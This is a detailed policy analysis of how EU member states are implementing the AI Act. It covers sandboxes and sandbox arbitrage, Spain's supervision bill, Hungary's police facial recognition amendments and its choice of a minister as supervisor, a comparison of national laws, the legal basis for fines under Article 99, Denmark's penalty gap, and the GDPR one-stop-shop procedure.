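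Article 57 mentions only administrative fines, so on its wording the protection does not cover criminal penalties such as those in the Irish law. The authorities can also still order corrections. If testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, they can suspend the work temporarily or permanently, and they must tell the EU's AI Office.

Participants also remain liable for damage. Suppose a telephone assistant like the one in the Spanish sandbox fails to report a test patient's chest pains, and the patient has a heart attack. The patient can sue the developer, even if the developer followed all of the authority's advice. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance for such claims.

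A sandbox does not certify anything, and even an excellent exit report does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. Some scholars want to add this presumption so that companies do not have to prove the same things twice. Others fear "risk-washing", in which a company uses its time in a sandbox to make a product look safer than it is. The concern about risk-washing is more persuasive while sandbox authorities are inexperienced, because under a presumption one authority's mistake would affect every other state.

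### Could a company carry a lenient result across the EU?

Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers choose the sandbox reputed to be the easiest. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises the same possibility and adds that some authorities may have more resources than others.

Suppose a Portuguese firm takes a hiring tool to a sandbox in another member state because the authority there asks few questions. The authority checks the tool for bias against women but not for age bias. The firm leaves with a favourable exit report, certifies its own product and sells it in Germany. A 58-year-old applicant then complains to the Federal Network Agency.

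The German agency must take the exit report positively into account but does not have to agree with it. It can test the tool for age bias and order the firm to correct or withdraw it. The lenient report may make the agency slower to suspect a problem but does not guarantee the firm access to the German market.

It is less clear whether the agency could fine the firm. Article 57 rules out fines "by the authorities", which includes authorities other than the one that ran the sandbox, and Article 58 requires participation to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. If the protection continued after the firm left, one careless authority could prevent 26 other states from punishing it. The protection probably covers only what the firm did under the sandbox plan, and not selling a biased tool afterwards, because a sandbox operates for a limited time before a product goes on sale.

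In return for this uncertain benefit, the firm would have to show a regulator its algorithms and any weaknesses in its product. The Spanish programme also took 14 months. Sandboxes are voluntary, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out of them. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms may prefer to rely on legal advice and their own assessments.

There is no sign of sandbox arbitrage so far, but companies have had almost no opportunity for it. Spain's participants included one French organisation, which had no other AI Act sandbox to choose from. In June 2025, Ahern found that 16 member states had not published detailed plans for sandboxes. The Digital Omnibus has moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027, so Ahern and others writing before July 2026 give the earlier date.

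Conflicting advice is a more realistic concern than arbitrage. Two honest firms with similar products could ask their national sandboxes how much human oversight is enough and get different answers. Each would design its product accordingly, and one might have to rebuild it when the standards are published. Sandboxes could also compete harmlessly, for example by offering computing power, synthetic data or a single contact for several regulators.

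### The Commission's common rules

The Commission will set out the common principles that Article 58 requires in an implementing act, a binding set of detailed rules. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and took comments until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), commented on the draft in March. On 1 April 2026, the last date for which the position is clear, the Commission had not adopted the act, as the European Parliamentary Research Service noted.

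In July, the Digital Omnibus required the act to also cover how sandboxes are governed and how authorities cooperate at national and EU level.

The draft implementing regulation sets general terms for participants, gives small and medium-sized companies priority, and lets authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. *Article 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the final act to cover sandbox plans and exit reports as well.

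These rules would make it harder for a state to attract companies with quick admission or lighter paperwork. They would do less to prevent lenient advice, because they concern procedure. Standards and the Commission's guidelines would have to specify how accurate a credit-scoring system must be, for example, because a common form for exit reports does not.

### Sandboxes in Germany, Malta and Brussels

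Spain tried out a sandbox before the common rules existed, and its bill would now repeal the 2023 decree and require AESIA to build a new sandbox. Germany has been more cautious, and the Network Agency still describes the implementing act as forthcoming on its page *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Bundesnetzagentur). Germany therefore has less to rebuild, but its officials have less experience advising companies on real systems.

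Malta could adapt an existing programme, the Technology Assurance Sandbox, which its Digital Innovation Authority has run since 2022. Ahern considers the sandbox well placed to meet the Act's requirements. But it was not designed for the Act, so its certificates and reports do not automatically have the effects set out in Article 57.

The Digital Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for start-ups and other smaller companies. It would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A tutoring system that Google built on its Gemini model would therefore belong in the EU sandbox, while a Spanish start-up that built a similar system on Gemini would need a national one.

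The European Parliament and Council drew this boundary to prevent overlap. It also limits arbitrage, because a company cannot choose between an AI Office sandbox and a national one for the same system. But the AI Office is allowed, not required, to open a sandbox, and if it never does, the companies it supervises could be left without one.

### Spain's bill

The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026, as the ministry (2026) announced, and sent it to the Congress of Deputies, the lower house. Congress referred it to a committee on 8 June, the latest step listed in an August dossier by its research department (Congreso de los Diputados). The bill is for an organic law, so it needs an absolute majority in Congress to pass.

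Despite having a dedicated agency, Spain would divide supervision among several bodies:

| Supervisor | AI systems |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Hiring, education, critical infrastructure, elections, most essential services, transparency duties and anything not assigned elsewhere |
| National and regional data protection authorities | Migration, borders and most biometric systems outside policing and justice |
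| General Council of the Judiciary, the judges' governing body | Policing and courts |
| Bank of Spain, the securities regulator and the insurance directorate | Credit scoring by the firms they oversee; pricing of life and health insurance |
| Existing product authorities | High-risk AI in most products in Section A of Annex I |

La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026) describes AESIA as the "referee" of this arrangement. If a product authority reports that it lacks the staff, money or equipment to supervise AI, AESIA takes over until the authority has them. Ireland's coordinating office has no such power. AESIA cannot, however, impose a common interpretation on the judges' council or on independent regulators such as the data protection agency.

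The choice of AESIA to supervise election-related AI is open to challenge because Article 74(8) requires the supervisor in this field to be as independent as a data protection authority, and AESIA is attached to the digital ministry. The bill would turn AESIA into a different type of public body within six months, but the government does not say in the preamble that this body would be independent.

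The bill also allows only supervisors and notifying authorities to run additional sandboxes, each in its own field, so that companies get advice from the body that will later enforce the rules. This is a sensible way to avoid conflicting advice within Spain, but it doesn't address differences with other countries.

### Penalties, and warnings for public bodies

The bill, in the form that the Congreso de los Diputados printed, sorts offences into three classes, with maximum fines that follow Article 99:

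- **Very serious:** using or selling prohibited AI, or failing to report a serious incident as a provider
- **Serious:** most breaches of the duties for high-risk systems, the main transparency breaches, and giving an authority misleading information
- **Minor:** breaches that are limited and easy to correct, including an incomplete answer or no answer to an authority's request

Article 99 does not expressly list the duty to report serious incidents, so each state sets its own penalty for breaching it. In Spain, a provider that conceals an incident falls into the first class, as does one that sells a banned system, whereas Germany's list of additional offences omits the duty.

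As in Germany, the treatment of information requests may give providers a reason not to respond. Spanish authorities could partly remedy this with coercive fines, which they could repeat until the provider complied. They could also ban or disconnect a system that posed an unacceptable risk. The limitation periods are one year for minor offences, three for serious ones and five for very serious ones.

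Public bodies would receive a warning and an order to correct the problem instead of a fine, although individual officials could face disciplinary action. The legal doubt about Germany's exemption also applies to Spain's.

The bill would also make central government more open about its use of AI. Each body would have to appoint an AI officer, and the government would keep an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures. But it could leave out systems that detect benefit fraud, so a person whose payments stop after software flags their claim might not find that software listed.

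## Hungary: police facial recognition and a minister as supervisor

The dispute in Hungary is about the state's own use of AI. In March 2025 parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, which at the time included joining a banned Pride march. That October the government made one of its ministers the general supervisor under the AI Act.

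### Live identification and searches of recordings

Police can use facial recognition live, by checking camera feeds against a watch list to identify people while they are still in view, or they can identify people later from existing footage. Both methods may use the same software. The preamble to the AI Act describes live identification as particularly intrusive because it can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from joining demonstrations.

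| | Live identification | Searches of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Banned for law enforcement in public places | Allowed, but high-risk |
| National law | Must permit it first, for the Act's three purposes only | May add restrictions |
| Approval | Before each use; in an emergency, police must request it within 24 hours | Beforehand or within 48 hours, but not for a first identification |
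| Start | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The exception for first identifications leaves a large gap, because identifying an unknown person in a crowd will often count as one. The Act will also forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case or a missing person. But a police system already in use in December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply. For now, the Act restricts a police search only if it counts as live.

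### The 2025 amendments

In February 2025 Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, declared that the organisers of Budapest Pride should not bother preparing that year's parade, as ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) records. On 18 March parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate, according to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis published by a network of digital rights groups. The changes took effect on 15 April:

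- **Assemblies:** the law now banned gatherings that broke the child protection law's rule against depicting or promoting homosexuality.
- **Penalties:** organising or attending a banned gathering became an infraction, an offence below the level of a crime. bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament* puts the maximum fine at 200,000 forints, about €500.
- **Facial recognition:** the authorities could use it to identify an unknown suspect in any infraction case. Previously the infraction had to be punishable by detention. ECNL's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* gives jaywalking as an example of what the wider power covers.

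A constitutional amendment then placed children's rights above every other fundamental right except the right to life. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, explains that the government used the amendment to justify the ban on assemblies.

The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences keeps the register that police search. It contains biometric templates (numerical descriptions of faces) made from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs. Under the standard procedure, the police send the institute an image, and a match counts only if two experts reach it independently. In infraction cases, the police can connect to the system directly. It returns the five closest matches, and officers decide which of them might be the suspect. A marcher suspected of an infraction therefore has less protection against misidentification than a burglary suspect whose image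 goes to the experts.

### Does the matching count as "real-time"?

Under the Act, identification is real-time if a system captures, compares and identifies faces "without a significant delay". The definition includes "limited short delays", so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which EDRi quotes, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place.

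EDRi argues that the Hungarian system can meet this definition. Police commonly film demonstrations, can open an infraction case on the spot and may already be connected to the register. The law does not require them to wait until the march is over. EDRi acknowledges that some of this is assumption, and it filed a freedom of information request with the police to check.

The Hungarian government could reasonably reply that the system analyses still images one at a time, so it does not scan a crowd as a camera linked to a watch list would. The preamble to the Act describes later identification as using material generated before the system is used, and a photograph taken ten minutes earlier arguably qualifies. The government could also argue that Article 5 bans using live identification, not having a law that fails to rule it out.

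If a police officer in Budapest photographs a marcher, submits the picture at once and has a name within ten minutes, while the person is still marching, the search is probably live, because analysing a still image adds no delay. It would not be live if she submitted the picture two days later. The Hungarian law allows both searches, so EDRi goes too far in treating the law itself as a breach of the Act, but it is right that police would break the Act by running immediate searches during a march.

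None of the Act's exceptions would apply to the police in this example. Attending a banned march does not involve missing people, terrorism or serious crime, and even organising one carries at most a year in prison. In ordinary identity checks, however, the preamble lets officers look up a person who cannot or will not give a name.

Hungary could also argue that Article 5 covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences, and that an infraction is not a crime. EDRi answers that EU courts consider the nature of the offence and the penalty, whatever the national label. That is convincing, because a fine for attending a banned march is meant to punish. EDRi also claims that Hungarian data protection law treats infractions as crimes, but this argument is weaker because the provision it cites lists the two separately.

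### Pride before and after the election

The Commission avoided a firm answer on whether Hungary's plans were legal. Its spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that this would depend on whether the police used the software live or afterwards. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that the Commission would examine the plans. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped write the Act, thought the law appeared to allow live surveillance at Pride. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reported that ECNL, the campaign group Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union had urged the Commission to start infringement proceedings. Days before the march, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition for an EU-wide ban on face recognition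 in public spaces.

The police banned the march, and Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, upheld the 2025 bans. Hundreds of thousands marched anyway. The police did not intervene, according to *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (Robson, 2026). Prosecutors later charged the mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, and the organiser of a banned Pride march in Pécs.

Orbán lost the election in April 2026, and on 21 April the EU's Court of Justice held that the child protection law's ban on showing such content to minors broke EU law. Prosecutors dropped both cases because of the judgment. The police then accepted that year's Budapest march without giving reasons, although the assembly ban was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, said in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene,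 2026) that the police might be applying the assembly law according to political pressure, and pointed out that they could have cited the EU judgment instead.

The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, was willing to amend the law on Pride if civil society groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). Six groups soon asked for an amendment, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). They also asked parliament to restore the earlier facial recognition law and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology.

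On 13 October 2026 parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the child protection law's restrictions on depicting sexual and gender diversity, according to Bayer (2026), in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*. The assembly ban depends on those restrictions, so it has probably lost its effect even if it remains on the statute book. The facial recognition power does not depend on them, so the police can probably still use it to identify a jaywalker. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions no change to that power, and rights advocates were still calling for a review of other Orbán-era laws.

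### A minister as supervisor

Hungary's implementing law, Act LXXV of 2025, took effect on 1 December 2025, except for two provisions that followed in August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act LXXV of 2025 on the implementation of the European Union Regulation*, the law sets the procedure for penalties under Article 99, including those for deployers, and lets the government choose the authorities.

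The government did so in Decree 344/2025. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Hungary* lists the minister for enterprise development as the market surveillance authority and the National Accreditation Authority as the notifying authority. The central bank supervises high-risk AI in financial institutions. Hungary had planned since 2024 to keep AI supervision away from its data protection authority. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this went against the European Data Protection Board's advice.

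A minister may be an acceptable supervisor for ordinary companies under the looser reading of Article 70, but not for police AI. Article 74(8) requires a supervisor as independent as a data protection authority, and a cabinet minister whom the prime minister can remove at will falls far short of that standard. Hungary would therefore breach the Act if it left high-risk police systems to the minister.

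Even if Hungary appointed an independent supervisor for those systems, complaints about illegal live identification might still go to the minister, because Article 74(8) mentions high-risk systems but not prohibited practices. A court could reject this literal reading on the grounds that the same software is high-risk when police use it lawfully.

The government can also replace a supervisor that annoys it without asking parliament, because it designates the authority by decree. The new government could use the same power to appoint an independent body.

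CMS notes that Hungary claims jurisdiction over any AI system whose output is used in the country, even if the provider is based elsewhere, which gives the minister wide authority over companies. The minister would probably find it easier to act against a foreign software company than against a police force overseen by a cabinet colleague.

### Who could act against the police?

Suppose that Hungarian police run live searches at a demonstration in 2027, and one of the demonstrators finds out.

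A person identified by police facial recognition could complain to the minister, who could order the police to stop but would have political reasons not to. Even this option did not exist when the police banned Pride in 2025. The AI Act's ban on live identification had applied since February, but Hungary had no implementing law until December.

The data protection authority is a better choice. The EU's directive on police data allows the police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, whether or not the search is live, so the authority could act without deciding what "real-time" means. It could also investigate before anyone received a fine. Benifei relied on the GDPR when he objected to the plans for Pride, but the directive is more relevant to police work. The authority's independence has been a problem before. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU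 law by ending the previous data protection supervisor's term early.

The courts can give the demonstrator a remedy if the police fine her. Hungarian judges must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law, and they can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the AI Act. But she would need to know that software had identified her, and the police might not tell her. The Kúria's decisions on Pride also suggest that she might not win quickly.

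If she lost in Hungary, she could go to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester by using facial recognition to identify and arrest him. The reasoning in that case would help her even if the Hungarian search did not count as live facial recognition, though a judgment could take years.

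The Commission could bring an infringement action, but only against Hungary as a state, and the AI Office cannot fine a national police force. Infringement actions work better against a law that is plainly incompatible with EU rules than against a search that the police deny. To prove a pattern of illegal searches, the Commission would need records that the police hold. EDRi asked the AI Office to request the technical details from Hungary, including how quickly police can connect to the register.

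Such actions are also slow. The Court of Justice ruled on the child protection law almost five years after parliament passed it. The Commission can ask for interim measures while a case is pending, but it must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. A planned live search of a large demonstration might meet that test if the Commission learned of it in time.

### States that allow live identification

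A state can refuse live police identification by not passing a law to permit it. Italy has allowed it since September 2026, with a judicial authority's approval.

In Germany, the Länder write most of the rules on preventing crime, and Hesse changed its police law in December 2024. Its police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to counter threats to life or the threat of a terrorist attack. A judge has to order the search. The police began using the system around Frankfurt's main station in 2025. The same search would be illegal in a neighbouring Land without such a law.

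Denmark's opt-out from EU justice policy exempts its police from the Act's ban on live identification and from its approval rule for identifying people from recordings. Danish police could use live identification without the Act's safeguards if Danish law allowed it, although the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. Ireland is exempt only in areas where it has stayed out of the EU's rules on police and judicial cooperation.

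## How the national laws compare, and the states without one

Six of the ten states below have an implementing law in force, and the other four have a bill or draft. The rows on Finland, France, the Netherlands and Poland mainly follow a tracker that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, last updated on 17 June 2026. A dash marks a point the tracker does not cover.

| State | Law and status | Lead authority | Market surveillance authorities | Public bodies | Sandbox |
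|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | In force since 2 August 2025, for seven of the eight original bans | Agency for Digital Government, a ministry agency | 3 | Fines only for activities like those of private firms | – |
| Italy | In force since 10 October 2025; fining powers since 23 October 2026 | National Cybersecurity Agency, under the prime minister | At least 5 | Left to the 2026 decree on penalties | Planned |
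| Hungary | In force since 1 December 2025 | Minister for enterprise development | 2 | – | – |
| Finland | In force since 1 January 2026 | Traficom, the transport and communications agency | Several existing bodies | – | – |
| Germany | In force since 29 July 2026 | Federal Network Agency, a telecoms and utilities regulator | Network Agency, BaFin, product regulators and the Länder's own | No fines | Planned |
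| Ireland | In force since 31 July 2026 | AI Office of Ireland, a new coordinating office | 14 | Fines of up to €1 million | Planned |
| Spain | Bill in Congress since June 2026 | AESIA, a dedicated AI agency | 6 national bodies, plus regional and product authorities | Warnings and orders | Pilot finished in June 2026; new one planned |
| Poland | Lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026 | Commission on Development and Safety of AI, a new body | 1 | – | – |
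| Netherlands | Draft published in April 2026 | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate, jointly | 10 | – | – |
| France | Bill | Consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate of the economy ministry | Several existing bodies | – | – |

Only Denmark had a law in force by the deadline of 2 August 2025, which it met by legislating for only part of the Act. A large civil service does not seem to have helped states act faster. By June 2026, Cyprus, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia had named their authorities, while France, Spain and Poland were still working on bills.

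Most governments prefer to use a body they already have. Among the ten, only Spain and Poland chose to build a new supervisor. Ireland's office is also new, but it coordinates other regulators. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, surveyed 19 countries in April and found that nine had given their telecoms regulators enforcement powers under the Act.

In five of the ten states (Denmark, France, Hungary, Italy and Spain), the lead authority is a minister or part of the government's own administration. That is probably lawful on the looser reading of Article 70, but if the EU's Court of Justice adopted the stricter reading, all five would have to reorganise. Denmark has a modest safeguard, because nobody can appeal its AI supervisors' decisions to a minister or any other administrative body.

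Nearly every state divides supervision among several bodies, but the number counted as doing so depends heavily on how countries are classified. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 bodies in the 27 member states and three neighbouring countries, and classed 67% of the countries as "federated" and 27% as centralised. The eight centralised countries include the Netherlands, whose draft law has ten authorities, and Germany and Spain, which also divide the work, but not Cyprus, where a single commissioner does everything. Reclassifying the Netherlands, Germany and Spain as federated would raise the federated share to 77%.

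Member states usually centralise the work of notifying authorities, which approve certifiers, and divide market surveillance among more bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans just before the 2025 deadline, found this pattern. Finland, with four notifying authorities, and Slovenia, with five, are exceptions.

The national laws are most alike in how they treat public bodies. Germany, Spain, Ireland and Denmark all spare their own agencies the fines that a company would face, though each does so differently. Denmark's method is the least visible. Its AI law refers to the general criminal code, under which courts can punish a public body only for activities comparable to those of private firms. A municipality that used a banned system to score welfare claimants would therefore probably escape a fine.

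Sandboxes offer little to compare yet. Spain has completed a pilot and Lithuania has launched some, while the other states have eight months left to meet the deadline.

*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that enforcement now poses a bigger challenge to the single market than national rules do. The table supports this, because the ten states differ far more in who enforces the Act, and against whom, than in what companies must do.

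### Counting the late states

In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute sorted the 27 member states by whether they had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority:

| Status in June 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Both designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
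| Neither (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The label "partly" overstates some states' progress. It covers states that have appointed one authority, but also those that have only published a bill or made an announcement. In Portugal's case, a junior minister had said which regulator would be appointed.

Germany has since moved into the top group, so the total for December 2026 is at least ten. It could be higher, because Poland's bill had only the later stages of the legislative process left and Greece expected to publish a draft in June.

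The official list of single points of contact gives a lower figure, with eight names in March 2026. The European Commission marked three of these, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. The list also left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had named a contact point in national law. It therefore reflects the Commission's progress in processing notifications as much as what governments have done. The nine states in the tracker's top group, plus Germany and Latvia, whose entry the Commission treated as final, bring the total to at least 11 states with a contact point by December.

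Neither count shows how many states can impose penalties. At most seven of the nine states in the top group had working penalties in June, because the general supervisors in Ireland and Italy could not yet seek or impose a fine. Both countries now have working penalties, as does Germany. Cullen International, which looked for laws instead of designations, found them in only three of the 19 countries it covered that April, with bills in another nine.

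Governments did much better at listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights. All 27 have done so. Hungary and Latvia each named one body, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each named 20. The task was easier because these bodies already existed and the states did not have to give them the power to fine anyone.

### Infringement actions

If a state fails to appoint an authority, the Commission can start an infringement procedure, as its page on market surveillance authorities mentions. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state normally has two months to reply. It can then send a formal demand, called a reasoned opinion, and finally take the state to the Court of Justice.

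No case of this kind over the AI Act appears to have become public by early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Commission has relied on persuasion. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities* that the Commission had sent governments a template for assessing whether their authorities had adequate resources and asked them to justify their choice of structure. After the deadline, 31 organisations called for "immediate and decisive action" in a letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works. They were concerned that governments that had missed the deadline would soon advise on whether to postpone parts of the Act.

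The Commission has acted against states for the same failure under other laws, at very different speeds. The Data Governance Act, which regulates data sharing, has applied since September 2023, and the Commission sent letters to 18 states in May 2024, according to Agence Europe. Under the Deforestation Regulation, states had to name authorities by 30 December 2023. The Commission opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland almost three years later, in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026).

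Of the six states that had no AI authority in June 2026, all but Croatia received a letter in one of those two rounds. That suggests the delay has more to do with how these governments handle new EU laws in general than with any objection to regulating AI.

A case would cost a late government little at first. The EU treaties let the Court impose a financial penalty in its first judgment only if a state has failed to notify the measures that turn a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win one case and then, if the state ignored the judgment, sue again for a penalty. Most governments will probably have passed their laws long before that.

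### Can anyone impose a fine without a national law?

The Act's duties apply even in a state without an implementing law, but whether anyone there can impose a fine depends on how one reads Article 99.

On one reading, the maximum fines apply even without a national law. Under Article 99(3), using a prohibited system "shall be subject to administrative fines" up to the stated maximum. An EU regulation applies directly, and this one states both the offence and the maximum fine, so a company can know what it risks. Data protection authorities already fine companies under very similar wording in the GDPR. This reading would also mean that a government can't shield its companies by doing nothing.

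On the other reading, Article 99 only sets limits on penalties that each state must first create. This has much more support in the text:

- Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties, including administrative fines. The European Commission accordingly asked governments to notify their national penalty rules.
- Article 99 does not give any named authority the power to fine. The next articles on penalties do: Article 100 empowers the European Data Protection Supervisor and Article 101 the Commission.
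- The comparison with the GDPR works against the first reading. Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority the power to impose the fines in Article 83, and the GDPR leaves only *other* penalties to national law. The AI Act leaves all of them to national law.

The principle of no penalty without law supports the same conclusion. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it, or more heavily than the law then allowed. The ban can also cover administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, as fines of up to €35 million surely are.

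The closest precedent is a 2004 Court of Justice judgment (case C-60/02) on an EU regulation that banned the transit of counterfeit goods but left the penalties to the member states. An Austrian court thought that Austrian law did not punish mere transit. The Court of Justice held that, if so, nobody could be criminally punished for it, even though this left Austrian law in conflict with the regulation. The Court had long applied this rule to directives, and it extended the rule to the regulation because the regulation depended on national law for its penalties, as Article 99 of the AI Act does.

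The second reading is therefore much stronger, and an authority that fined a company under Article 99 alone would probably lose in court. A state might not need a special AI law if an older statute already let one of its regulators fine companies for breaching EU product rules in general. But the fine would still depend on national law, and the statute would have to cover the AI Act clearly enough for a company to foresee the penalty.

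Suppose a dating site in Vienna builds a chatbot on another company's model and lets it pose as a single woman from November 2026 to May 2027. Austria's penalty law takes effect in March 2027. The site breaks the transparency rules for the whole period, but an Austrian authority could fine it only for what it did from March, and could not fine it at all if it had fixed the chatbot in February.

Subscribers would have some other options in the meantime. Approved consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act under the EU's directive on representative actions, so one could ask a court to stop the deception. If the site misused personal data, the data protection authority could act. Where the EU's AI Office supervises a system, the Office can impose fines under the Act itself, without waiting for a national law. None of these options replaces an authority that takes complaints free of charge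 and can inspect the software.

### Denmark's gap

Denmark legislated on time but still lacked penalties for some of the rules in force. The digital minister said when she introduced the bill in February 2025 that its purpose was to supervise prohibited AI (Olsen (2025), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*). A second law was to cover the rest of the Act.

The first law, Denmark's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (Folketinget, 2025), divides responsibility for the bans among three authorities. The Agency for Digital Government handles the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, scraping facial images and reading emotions at work or school. The data protection authority handles the bans on predicting who will commit a crime and using biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits. The Court Administration covers the courts' own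 administrative use of AI. The law omits the eighth ban, on live facial recognition by police, from which Denmark is exempt.

These authorities can enter business premises without a court order, test a system on the spot and temporarily stop its sale while they investigate a risk. Fines are criminal penalties, so a court normally has to impose them, although the minister can let offenders who plead guilty pay without a trial.

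The transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the Danish ministry was still working out who would supervise them. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a person who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The business association Dansk Industri objected that companies could not postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year.

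The newspaper's summary that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor is too broad, because three existed. What was missing was an authority for the newly applicable rules:

| Rules | In application | Supervisor and fines under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Seven original bans | Since February 2025 | Yes |
| Transparency duties | Since August 2026 | No |
| Two new bans, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Since December 2026 | No |
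| High-risk duties | From December 2027 | No |

Section 4 of the Danish law tells the authorities to ensure compliance with the AI Act as a whole, but section 2 makes them market surveillance authorities only for the bans. Sections 8 and 10 limit their orders on breaches of the Act, and fines, to the seven listed bans. A Danish court could therefore fine an employer whose software reads the emotions of call-centre staff, but it could not fine a shop under the AI Act for an advert with an unlabelled deepfake, even though Article 99 sets a maximum fine for that breach. Because Danish fines are criminal, the principle of no penalty without law applies without any dispute over how to classify them.

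The government had planned to avoid this with a second bill. Folketinget's *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag* explains that the bill would replace the 2025 law and cover the whole Act, including transparency and high-risk systems. Folketinget's legislative programme scheduled it for late February 2026, and the draft had a start date of 2 August, according to Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Danish regions. Denmark then held an election in March, and the bill lapsed. The ministry told reporters in August that it expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the new parliamentary year, which began in October.

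There is no sign that parliament has since passed the bill, so the gap appears to remain. It has probably widened, because two new bans, described in the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, took effect on 2 December and are not on the Danish list. The list therefore gives no Danish authority the job of acting against companies that supply such systems. A separate bill, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), went out for consultation in September, but it concerns public bodies that use personal data in AI systems and would not appoint the missing supervisor.

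In September, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government announced that it had completed its first inspections for AI practices prohibited by the Act's original bans (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)).

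## The enforcement record of the GDPR's one-stop-shop

National authorities have barely begun to enforce the AI Act, but they have enforced the GDPR since 25 May 2018. Under the one-stop-shop, a company's lead authority drafts decisions in cross-border cases, and other authorities can object to them. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which every member state's authority has a seat, settles the dispute.

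### How a cross-border case works

Suppose a woman in Vienna believes that a social network with its EU headquarters in Dublin is using her photographs unlawfully. She can complain to the Austrian authority, which remains her contact while the case goes through these steps:

1. The authorities identify the lead (Article 56). It is the authority in the state of the company's main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, that office counts instead. Here the lead is Ireland.
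2. The Irish authority investigates and shares what it learns with the other authorities concerned. These include any that received a complaint and any whose residents the case substantially affects.
3. Ireland sends them a draft decision (Article 60), and they have four weeks to object. An objection must explain what is wrong with the draft and what risk it creates for people's rights. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
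4. If Ireland accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others get two more weeks. If it rejects one, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.
5. The EDPB rules on the objections (Article 65), normally within a month and by a two-thirds majority. It can take another month over a complex case. If it still lacks that majority, a simple majority is enough.
6. Ireland adopts the final decision within a month of receiving the EDPB's ruling, and has to follow it.

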